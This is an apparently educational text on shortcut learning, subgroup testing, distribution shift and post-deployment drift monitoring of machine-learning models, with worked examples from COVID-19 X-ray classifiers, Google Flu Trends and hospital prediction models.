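A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data for reasons unrelated to what the developer wants the model to detect. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model to find out how it worked.

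DeGrave and colleagues followed the earlier researchers in taking the two kinds of image from separate places. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, and the 408 X-rays with it came from websites and figures in scientific papers. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. On held-out images from the same sources, the model had an AUC of 0.992. On images from hospitals in one region of Spain, its AUC was 0.76, losing about half of its advantage over chance. When they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original ones, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Simpler models did no better on the new images.

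To find the shortcuts, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. These letters differed in style between the sources. A saliency map is only a clue, so the researchers tested it by swapping the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the image without it rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Very few of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

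DeGrave and colleagues could not intervene on the disease, but they could change the model's input, which established that the letters affected the prediction. They also found that external validation can miss shortcuts. Models can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from other hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 status in both the training and external data, the shortcut still works in the external test and raises the score. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

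DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of these models was likely "rare or nonexistent", so they probably harmed few patients. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study contribute images both with and without the disease, so that knowing the hospital no longer reveals the label.

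Another well-known shortcut involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. The drain is visible on an X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports that large pretrained image models need fewer training images and perform better overall but can still learn this shortcut. General-purpose models that handle both images and text have similar problems. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that further training on images with misleading cues made two such models more accurate on images of that kind but less accurate on ordinary ones.

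### Scores by subgroup

A blind spot is a kind of case on which a model does badly despite a good average score. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines this formally as a group of cases that have something in common and whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen amount. If the cases didn't need to have something in common, any collection of the model's errors would count.

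The simplest way to find blind spots is to divide the test set by a recorded feature, such as age or sex, and score each part separately. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 held-out patients, 20 of whom are on kidney dialysis, and the model is right for 900. If it were right for only half of the dialysis patients, instead of 90%, its overall accuracy would fall by just 0.8 percentage points. This is less than the 1.9-point margin of error on the overall score, so the hospital would not notice the failure without scoring dialysis patients separately.

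The separate score is very imprecise, however. Suppose the model is right for 15 of the 20 dialysis patients, or 75%. A 95% interval for its true accuracy p in such patients contains every value that satisfies

|0.75 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20).

These values range from about 53% to 89%. The model might be little better than chance for dialysis patients, or nearly as good as it is for everyone else. To reduce the margin of error to 5 percentage points either way, the hospital would need about 290 dialysis patients. If they make up 2% of all patients, it would need more than 14,000 test cases in total.

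Large datasets don't always solve this problem, because the combinations that reveal a shortcut may be rare or hard to label. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studied the chest-drain shortcut using a collection of 224,316 X-rays, but its test set had only 25 patients for each combination of collapsed lung and drain. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the smallest groups in most datasets had just two cases, so a model could classify both correctly by luck. The scores used to choose between repaired models were sometimes misleading.

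Testing many groups produces false alarms. If a hospital checks 40 groups that all have the same true accuracy, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect two false alarms. It can reduce them by setting a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more real failures. A better remedy is to retest each flagged group on new cases.

Even a precise subgroup score describes only one trained model. Ginjala and colleagues found that the error rate for Black speakers, the group their system served worst, varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six random seeds used in training. The usual 95% interval for a single model was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for random variation in the test recordings but not in training. Testing on more recordings did not remove the differences between seeds. A developer who retrains a model therefore needs to repeat the subgroup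 tests, even if nothing else has changed.

Subgroup scores also require a record of the feature that defines the subgroup. A hospital that has not recorded which X-rays show a chest drain cannot compare a model's scores for patients with and without one.

### Shifted data and paired inputs

Testers can also run a shifted test, in which they score the model on a set of cases that differs from the training data in a known way, such as photographs from a new camera. This can reveal a weakness that affects no recorded subgroup in the original data. However, the score is an average, so it can hide a failure on a few cases, and it applies only to the shift the testers chose. When D'Amour and colleagues compared retrained models, those that did well on one kind of image distortion did not reliably do well on another. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that passes several shifted tests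 will pass the next.

A more specific test compares a model's outputs on two versions of an input that differ in a single respect. D'Amour and colleagues did this with models that score how similar two sentences are. Each model scored "a doctor is walking" against "a woman is walking" and then against "a man is walking". A model that doesn't associate the job with either sex should give the same score both times. Across many occupations, the difference between the two scores correlated with the real share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, even though all of them had similar accuracy on the standard test.

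A paired test changes one feature and keeps everything else fixed, so it can show that the feature affects the output. But it tests only that feature, and the result can be misleading. Pasting letters into an X-ray may leave an unnatural edge that affects the model, so DeGrave and colleagues compared their swaps with swaps of random patches. The changed feature may also be relevant to the prediction. Kidney function varies over the day, for example, so a good model of kidney injury might have a legitimate reason to use the time of a test.

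*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model's internal numbers may contain information about which hospital an image came from even if its predictions don't use it. In one experiment it describes, a researcher filtered hospital information out of the features that one model extracts from tissue images. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. To test whether predictions depend on a suspected feature, the review recommends changing that feature while keeping the medical content the same, then checking whether the predictions change.

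### Automated discovery of failing groups

All these tests require someone to suspect a feature in advance. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, study methods that search for failing groups without such a suspicion. Their own method, PlaneSpot, works as follows:

1. Run a set of labelled images through the model and save the list of numbers that its last internal layer produces for each one.
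2. Compress each list to two numbers, so that images the model represents similarly lie close together on a map.
3. Group images that are close on the map and about which the model is similarly confident.
4. Rank the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.
5. Have a person look at the top groups and describe what the images in each have in common.

The last step can mislead. Suppose a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors may return only the other 10%, and a person looking at them may conclude that the model always fails on such photographs. To find the true error rate, the tester needs to score the model on new photographs of zebras with people.

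Discovery methods are also hard to evaluate. Nobody has a complete list of a model's blind spots on real images, so nobody can calculate what share of them a method finds or how many of its discoveries are false. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem by generating simple pictures of shapes and deliberately mislabelling certain combinations in training, so that they knew where the model would fail. But these pictures have far fewer features than medical images, so success on them is weak evidence that a method will find real failures in a hospital.

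Later methods try to explain the failures as well as find them. Many use a separate language model to describe each group of errors, but Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that such descriptions may have little to do with why the original model failed. Their method works on models that first predict recognisable concepts, such as "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, and then use those concepts to predict the diagnosis. It groups errors by the concepts the model got wrong. This explains the failures more directly, but it works only for models built this way, and their developers must choose the concepts beforehand. Some of the groups reflect noise, so the method also ranks them by how consistent their errors are.

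Another approach is to look for cases that a shortcut doesn't fit. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied a fixed disturbance to a trained model's inputs and recorded which predictions changed. Predictions tended to change more often for these exceptions than for cases that fit the shortcut, which are all covered by one shared rule. Kumar used this method on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Giving the detected exceptions more weight in training raised accuracy in the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% achieved when the groups were fully known.

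### Models that abstain

A developer who cannot find every blind spot may let the model abstain, which means passing some cases to a person instead of making a prediction. The developer scores how uncertain or unfamiliar each input is and sets a threshold above which the model abstains. A lower threshold avoids more errors but creates more work for staff.

One such score is the amount of disagreement between several trained versions of the model. Underspecification is useful here because models that agree on familiar cases may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Pairs of the photo models that D'Amour and colleagues retrained disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs and on 51% of photographs showing the same types of object in unusual settings.

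Disagreement between models does not reveal a shortcut that they all share, and models tend to share one in a structural failure. A model's own confidence is no more reliable as a warning. For one X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, the model studied by DeGrave and colleagues put the odds of disease at about 22,000 to 1. Changing only the letters on the image reduced the odds to about 80 to 1, which shows that much of the model's confidence came from the letters.

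*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) measured a related weakness in detectors of unfamiliar inputs. In one of its examples, a model learns to recognise hair colour from photographs in which hair colour is correlated with sex. A photograph of a bald man contains no hair to classify, but it does contain male features that the model learned to associate with a hair colour. In one experiment, a detector set to accept 95% of familiar inputs wrongly accepted 37% of unrelated images, but 74% of unfamiliar images that contained the misleading feature. A detector that works well on obviously strange inputs may therefore miss the inputs on which a shortcut is most likely to cause an error.

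### Choosing which differences to test

Inputs can differ in too many ways to test them all. Just twenty yes-or-no features define more than a million combinations, and most would contain too few patients to give a useful score. Testers therefore have to choose which differences to test, and the data alone give them little help. For example, in X-rays of treated patients, a collapsed lung and a chest drain may predict the label equally well, and the images don't show which one will still predict it elsewhere.

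Causal knowledge narrows the choice of stress tests. A tester who knows that doctors insert the drain after they diagnose a collapsed lung can work out that undiagnosed patients won't have one. Those patients would benefit most from a diagnosis, so the tester knows to score the model on collapsed lungs without drains. Someone who doesn't know why the drain is there has no more reason to test for it than for any other object in the image, and can only guess or copy tests that exposed failures in other models. D'Amour and colleagues therefore think that designing good stress tests requires knowledge of the field.

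Part of this work can be automated. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* had a language model rate how likely each of 120 visual features was to be a shortcut for a collapsed lung, without giving it any chest-drain labels. The method still relies on medical knowledge, which the language model learned from text instead of from a doctor, so it can miss shortcuts that nobody has written about.

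Labelled cases from the place where a model will be used can help show which of several models will work best there. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the tissue images from the new hospitals, fewer than 1,000 images. The models' accuracy on this sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on the rest, so the sample would have been enough to choose the best model. A hospital could choose a model this way without knowing why it was better, but it would have to wait for the labels, and the result would hold only for patients like those in the sample.

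Once testers know that a feature should not matter, they can add that requirement to training. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) explores this for a prostate cancer model, using what clinicians expect from experience. If the procedure was underspecified, the requirement need not reduce held-out accuracy, as the kidney model without time stamps showed. In a structural failure, held-out accuracy falls. For example, a skin-cancer model that does not use the doctors' ink will score worse on the old photographs, even if it is safer for new patients.

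## How do developers detect that the data have changed?

Tests before release can only use data that already exist, and the world may change afterwards. Google Flu Trends, which Google ran from 2008 to 2015, is the best-known example of a predictive model harmed by such changes. It estimated the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness, based on how often people searched Google for certain phrases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes official figures, but Google's estimates came out a week or two earlier.

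Google's developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points and chose 45 terms that had risen and fallen with flu. With so many candidates, some terms were bound to match for reasons unrelated to illness. The developers removed searches about high school basketball by hand because basketball and flu only happen to share a season, but other terms that tracked winter rather than flu probably remained. The model then missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that Google updated the model in September 2009 using data from the start of the pandemic.

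The updated Google Flu Trends model gave estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Its estimates exceeded the CDC's figures by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season and were more than double them in the next. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the model also put the 2012–13 peak three weeks late.

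Changes to the search engine are a more likely cause of the model's overestimates than alarming news coverage, which may have led healthy people to search for flu that winter but cannot explain why the overestimates lasted two years. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase flu-related searches even if flu did not increase. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the full list of 45 terms.

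Developers could see Google's errors without knowing the cause, because the CDC kept publishing figures they could compare with the model's estimates. Even a simple projection from CDC data three weeks old was more accurate than Google's model. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) argues that earlier critics were too harsh, because they compared Google's estimates with final CDC figures that nobody had at the time. The CDC's provisional figures also contained errors, but outside the 2012–13 season, Google's average squared error was still about 2.5 times as large as theirs. Kandula and Shaman then corrected each estimate using Google's and the CDC's figures from the previous three weeks. This cut the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, so routine correction could have prevented the worst failures even if nobody knew their cause.

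### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes. They can split it in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, but P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome for a given input, stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, when the rules for diagnosis are the same for both. The model may do worse because it has seen few young patients, although what it learned about elderly patients is still true.

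In label shift, the frequency of the outcome, P(Y), changes, but people with the outcome look the same as before, and so do people without it. This can happen in a flu outbreak. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have a fever, as do 20% of the others. If 10% of all patients have flu, then 8% have flu with a fever and 18% have a fever without flu, so a feverish patient has an 8/26, or 31%, chance of having flu. If the share with flu rises to 30%, that chance becomes 24/38, or 63%. A model that still estimates 31% is badly calibrated. Its AUC stays the same, because the scores have not changed among patients with flu or among those without it.

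Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same inputs now imply a different outcome. New clinical guidelines can cause it by changing which patients count as having a disease. Google Flu Trends was affected by concept drift if the same number of searches came to indicate less flu. A model can also cause concept drift when people act on its predictions. Label shift also changes P(Y | X), as the fever example shows, but leaves P(X | Y) unchanged.

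Several kinds of shift often occur together. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years. During that time, both the rate of injury and its relation to the inputs changed. The models still ranked patients well, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate.

It can also be hard to tell which kind of change has occurred. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) report the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. In one of their examples, a software update to X-ray equipment subtly altered the mammograms that a model read. The rate at which the model would have recalled women for further tests tripled, although neither the model nor the women had changed. They class this as covariate shift, but if the same pixel values now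 represent different tissue, P(Y | X) has changed as well. They also warn that a fall in accuracy isn't enough to identify concept drift, because covariate shift and label shift can cause the same fall.

### Comparing old inputs with new ones

The inputs to a model are available immediately, so most detectors compare recent inputs with a reference sample, such as the training data. Take a hospital whose patients have become older:

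| Age | Share of patients before | Share now |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 50% | 30% |
| 65 to 79 | 30% | 30% |
| 80 and over | 20% | 40% |

The population stability index, which banks use to check whether loan applicants still resemble those a credit model was built on, adds up the changes across such bins. If pᵢ is the old share of bin i and qᵢ is the new one,

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The youngest group contributes (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.102, the middle group contributes nothing, and the oldest contributes (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.139. The total is about 0.24. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as minor and values above 0.25 as large, so this shift falls just short of large.

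That rule ignores sample size. With ten bins and only 100 cases in each sample, the index averages roughly 0.2 even if nothing has changed, because small samples differ by chance. With 10,000 cases in each, it averages about 0.002.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does allow for sample size, and it needs no bins. It compares the share of patients at or below each age in the two samples and finds the largest gap. Here the shares under 65 are 50% and 30%, and the shares under 80 are 80% and 60%, so the largest gap is at least 20 percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each sample, chance alone would produce a gap above about 6 points only 5% of the time. With 100,000 in each, that threshold falls to about 0.6 points. A large hospital system will therefore get statistically significant results for changes too small to matter.

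Both methods look at one input at a time, so they can miss a change in how inputs go together. Rotalinti and colleagues mention age and obesity, whose relation may change as lifestyles do. The spread of ages and the spread of weights could each stay the same while the obese patients became younger. A kernel two-sample test can detect this because it compares whole cases. A kernel is a function κ that measures how similar two cases are, usually close to 1 for near-identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The test estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

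MMD² = (average κ between two old cases) + (average κ between two new cases) − 2 × (average κ between an old case and a new one).

If old and new cases come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If the averages are 0.6 within each sample but 0.5 across them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. To judge whether that could be chance, the tester pools the old and new cases, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates the result. Comparing every pair is slow for large samples, and the result depends on the choice of kernel.

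Developers can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. They train it on half the data and score it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it can do no better than guessing. With 1,000 test cases, half old and half new, an accuracy above about 53% would be evidence of a shift. Staff can then inspect the cases with the highest predicted probability of being new, which might, for instance, all come from one clinic.

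### A shift can be harmless

None of these comparisons uses the outcome, so they cannot show whether the model has become worse. Consider three models that the hospital might be using when its patients become older:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, under 65 | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy, 65 to 79 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy, 80 and over | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy before | 90% | 88.5% | 81% |
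| Overall accuracy now | 90% | 83.5% | 86% |

Model B's overall accuracy fell from 88.5% (0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 70) to 83.5% (0.3 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.4 × 70). The stability index is 0.24 for all three models, but one model's accuracy is unchanged, one's fell by 5 points and one's rose by 5. The hospital could have predicted these results from the subgroup scores, as long as the accuracy within each age group stayed the same.

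Concept drift can break that assumption without changing the inputs. Suppose the hospital's patients stay exactly as they were, but a new home-care service halves the number of frail patients who return. A model that predicts readmission would now overestimate the risk for frail patients. The stability index would be zero, and a more sensitive comparison of the inputs would not help, because the inputs have not changed.

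### Tracking errors

Once the true outcomes arrive, developers can monitor the errors directly. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a simple rule known as DDM. After i cases, let pᵢ be the share the model has got wrong and let sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i) be its standard error. The detector remembers the values, p_min and s_min, from the point at which pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. It gives a warning when

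pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2s_min,

and declares drift when the 2 becomes a 3. The developers then train a new model using only the cases since the warning.

If a model has been wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, s is 0.95 percentage points and the drift level is about 12.8%. If its error rate then doubles to 20%, DDM will declare drift after about 240 more cases. A longer record delays the alarm because the earlier correct predictions keep the average error rate down. After 10,000 cases with 10% errors, the same doubling would take about 640 cases to detect.

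Gama and colleagues tested the rule on 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market that had expanded into neighbouring regions. The task was to predict whether the price would be above or below its recent average. A model trained on all the earlier data was wrong 18.7% of the time on the final day. Using DDM to decide how much past data to discard reduced this to 10.4%, which matched the best result the team could find by trying 134 starting dates with hindsight. But the benefit depended on the model. On some artificial datasets, a very simple neural network did slightly worse with the detector than without it.

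Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, addressed the problem of long records with a method called ADWIN. It keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it at different points into an older and a newer part. If the average error in the two parts differs by more than a threshold, it discards the older part. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so developers don't have to guess in advance how fast changes will happen. They also proved limits on how often ADWIN raises a false alarm or misses a change.

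Neither detector can detect a change until the labels arrive. Flu figures take a week or two, but readmission labels take 90 days. Estimating accuracy sooner requires further assumptions.

### False alarms and delay

Monitoring many inputs produces false alarms for the same reason as testing many subgroups. If a hospital tests 20 independent inputs at the 5% level and none of them has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

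1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A developer who tests 20 inputs every week at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm a week. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each input is tested at 0.25%. This brings the chance of any false alarm in a given week back to about 5%, but it doesn't account for repeating the tests every week. At 5% a week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

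Control charts, which engineers developed to monitor factories, deal with repetition by setting the average time between false alarms. The simplest kind raises an alarm whenever a single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal. This works well for sudden, large changes, but it ignores a run of readings that are all slightly too high. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds them up. Let z be this week's error rate minus its normal level, in standard deviations. Each week the chart updates a running total,

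Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, often 0.5, stops small random deviations from accumulating. If the error rate rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the total grows by an average of about 0.5 a week. A second total, built the same way, tracks falls.

The choice of h sets the balance between false alarms and delay. These are standard figures for charts that watch for changes in both directions, with k = 0.5 and independent, normally distributed readings:

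| Chart | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect a change of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading beyond 3 standard deviations | 370 | 44 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 168 | 8 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 10 |

Raising the alarm threshold h from 4 to 5 makes false alarms almost three times rarer but delays detection by about two weeks. The right choice depends on how much harm a faulty model could do in those two weeks and how much work it takes to investigate an alarm.

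Real readings are often not independent, which makes false alarms more frequent than in the table. For example, Google Flu Trends' error in one week helped predict its error in the next. Tosi and Theobald note in *OPTWIN* that even leading automatic detectors of concept drift raise many false alarms.

### Failing Loudly

An early systematic comparison of input detectors came from Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*. They wanted machine-learning systems to give warnings, as ordinary software does when it receives the wrong kind of input. They took two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and altered the test images in known ways. For example, they added noise, rotated some images or removed most examples of one digit. They then counted how often each method detected the shift at the 5% level:

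| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier for old versus new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with a Bonferroni correction, to the probabilities that the image model produced. One likely reason is that it needs far fewer tests. A digit image has 784 pixels, so testing each pixel separately requires a significance threshold of about 0.006%, but the model gives only ten probabilities, one per digit. The method is also convenient because developers already have the model's outputs. However, those outputs depend only on the inputs, so this method, like the others,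 cannot detect concept drift.

Averages also hid large differences between shifts. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts but 14% of small ones. When only a tenth of the images had changed, it detected the shift 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% of the time with 10,000. Similarly, only part of a hospital's data changes when one of its clinics changes its equipment.

Some of the detected shifts did no harm. In one experiment, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other. The detectors flagged the change, but the model was just as accurate on the new photographs. They also flagged the standard split of the digit collection into training and test sets, which researchers had treated as random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set. To tell harmful shifts from harmless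 ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggested having people label the cases that look most unlike the old data and checking the model on those. This still requires some labels, but far fewer than checking a full sample.

### Separating change from harm

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose testing for change and for harm as two separate hypotheses. They cite a review finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They also complain that much of the existing monitoring is manual and sporadic.

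Let p₀ be the distribution of the data before release and p₁ the distribution afterwards. The hypothesis about the data is that p₀ = p₁. The hypothesis about performance is that

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ,

where M₀ and M₁ are the model's scores before and after release, and τ is the largest loss that clinicians consider acceptable. In the older patients example, a hospital would reject the first hypothesis for all three models but would have reason to reject the second only for model B. Specifying τ forces the hospital to decide in advance how much loss matters, which a test of the inputs never does.

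This test needs many labels. Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting model B's fall from 88.5% to 83.5%, testing at the 5% level. It would need about 600 labelled cases from each period if any loss counted, but about 3,700 if τ is 3 points, because the true loss exceeds τ by only 2 points. A hospital with few labels will usually fail to reject the hypothesis even if the model has become worse, so failing to reject it doesn't demonstrate that performance has held up, although Dolin and colleagues say the test is useful for this. To demonstrate that the model is still good enough, the hospital would have to reverse the hypotheses and show that the loss is smaller than τ.

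An average score can hide poor performance for some patients, so Dolin and colleagues add a test that marks each prediction as right or wrong and checks whether the joint distribution of these marks and the patients' characteristics has changed. The test could detect that a model had become worse for elderly patients and better for young ones, even if its overall accuracy had stayed the same.

In Dolin and colleagues' scheme, a significant change in the data triggers the performance test. This order requires fewer labels, but it is safe only if the first stage can detect every harmful change. Input tests cannot detect concept drift, so the scheme includes a separate test that compares inputs and outcomes together and therefore needs labels from the start. In the home-care example, a hospital that ran only the input tests first would never reach the performance test. Regularly checking a small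 random sample of outcomes, whether or not the inputs have changed, would reduce that risk.

Dolin and colleagues prefer these tests to models that retrain themselves continuously. Such models can adapt quickly, but they need a steady supply of labels, may fit random fluctuations and leave auditors without a fixed version to examine. The tests assume that cases within each period are drawn independently from one distribution, and Dolin and colleagues leave changes within a period to future work.

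### Current practice

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 sources on monitoring, 100 of them academic publications and the rest documents such as company websites and guides to software tools. Simple methods were the most common. To detect changes in inputs, 19 sources used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and nine used the stability index, but only one used MMD and one used a cumulative sum. The review left out papers that only proposed a new detector, so these numbers reflect what people build into monitoring systems more than what researchers have invented.

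When labels are available, most systems compare predictions with outcomes, using measures such as accuracy. Nearly half of the sources described monitoring that needs no labels. Naveed and colleagues warn that these methods may detect changes that don't affect performance. Frequent alerts about harmless changes lead to alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding, but preventing it was a goal in only one source.

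There is little evidence about how well these systems work in practice. About 13% of the sources evaluated a method in an industrial setting or with practitioners. Just over half relied on laboratory tests, simulations or similar exercises, and almost a quarter offered no evaluation beyond a small example. Most of the tool vendors' documents mentioned no limitations.

Engineers usually choose what to monitor based on past incidents, intuition or trial and error, and often set alert thresholds by hand. Naveed and colleagues recommend that monitoring systems also record events around the model, such as policy changes and changes to the systems that supply its data. In the mammography example, a chart of recall rates could have shown the sudden rise, but staff would have needed a record of the software update to know to adjust the model's threshold instead of looking for a rise in cancer.

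## Can a loss of accuracy be detected before the true outcomes are known?

A hospital has to wait 90 days to learn whether its readmission model was right about a patient, but it has the patient's inputs and the model's prediction on the day of discharge. Several methods are designed to estimate the model's accuracy from this data. They all depend on an assumption about how outcomes relate to inputs, because inputs and predictions alone are not enough to determine accuracy.

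Two hospitals could have patients with identical records, but with each patient at the second having the opposite outcome to the matching patient at the first. If the model is right for 90% of patients at the first hospital, it is right for only 10% at the second. The inputs, predictions and predicted probabilities are the same at both, so any estimate of accuracy based only on these will also be the same, and must be wrong for at least one hospital.

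*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument precise. It proves that someone who knows the complete distribution of old inputs and outcomes, and the complete distribution of new inputs, can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if some assumption about the shift determines the new P(Y | X). Anyone who knew the new P(Y | X) could also build the best possible classifier, so in general, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding that classifier. Therefore, no single method works for every kind of shift.

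The choice of assumption can matter even for a very simple rule. Suppose a clinic predicts flu for every patient with a fever. As in the earlier example, 10% of patients have flu, and fever affects 80% of those with flu and 20% of the others. The rule is then right for 80% of patients, and 26% of patients have a fever. Later, the share with a fever rises to 38%. Here are three possible reasons:

| Why more patients have a fever | Share with flu now | Accuracy of the rule now |
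|---|---|---|
| A flu outbreak (label shift) | 30% | 80% |
| Other clinics start to refer their feverish patients, whatever the cause (covariate shift) | 13% | 72% |
| Another illness that causes fever is spreading | 10% | 68% |

The unlabelled data are the same in all three cases, so the temperature records alone are not enough to choose the right row. A doctor who knows why more patients have a fever can choose it.

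### Reweighting old cases

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, so the inputs may change but P(Y | X) may not. It estimates the new average loss from n old labelled cases, counting each one more or less heavily according to how common such cases have become:

estimated loss = (1/n) × [w(x₁) × L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + w(xₙ) × L(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x). In the hospital whose patients became older, the share aged 80 and over rose from 20% to 40%, so each old case from that group counts twice. The share under 65 fell from 50% to 30%, so each of those cases counts 0.6 times. For model B, this gives the same 83.5% accuracy as before.

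With hundreds of inputs, the hospital cannot sort patients into groups this way. It can instead train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, as some drift tests do. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an old case a probability h of being new, that case gets a weight of h / (1 − h). A case with h = 75% therefore counts three times.

Only some inputs affect the result. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls an input a "prediction error modifier" if it is associated with the size of a model's errors. Age was a prediction error modifier for model B but not for model A, which was equally accurate at every age.

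Importance weighting fails if P(Y | X) changes, as it did when a new home-care service halved the number of frail patients who returned. It also fails if some of the new cases are unlike any in the old data, because there are then no similar old cases to weight. Even without these problems, very unequal weights make the estimate imprecise. If a group grows from 1% of patients to 30%, each of its old cases counts 30 times, and 1,000 labelled cases become roughly as informative as 105 equally weighted ones.

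Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead, with w(y) = p_new(y) / p_old(y). The clinic can estimate the new share of patients with flu, q, without testing anyone. If fever is as common as before among patients with and without flu, then 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.38, so q = 30%. If the extra fevers come from another illness, this estimate is three times the true share. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes a less restrictive assumption, called sparse joint shift, in which the outcome's frequency and a few inputs may change together. The developer still has to decide whether this assumption holds.

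### Using the model's own confidence

A model's confidence in a prediction is the probability it assigns to the answer it chose. If a well-calibrated model makes three predictions with confidences of 95%, 80% and 65%, it should get 80% of them right on average, which is the mean of the three confidences. The simplest confidence-based method therefore estimates accuracy by averaging the model's confidence across its predictions.

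But neural networks tend to be overconfident. When Garg and colleagues tested the method on images collected separately from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, its estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points. Adjusting the probabilities to fit held-out cases cut the average error to 6 points.

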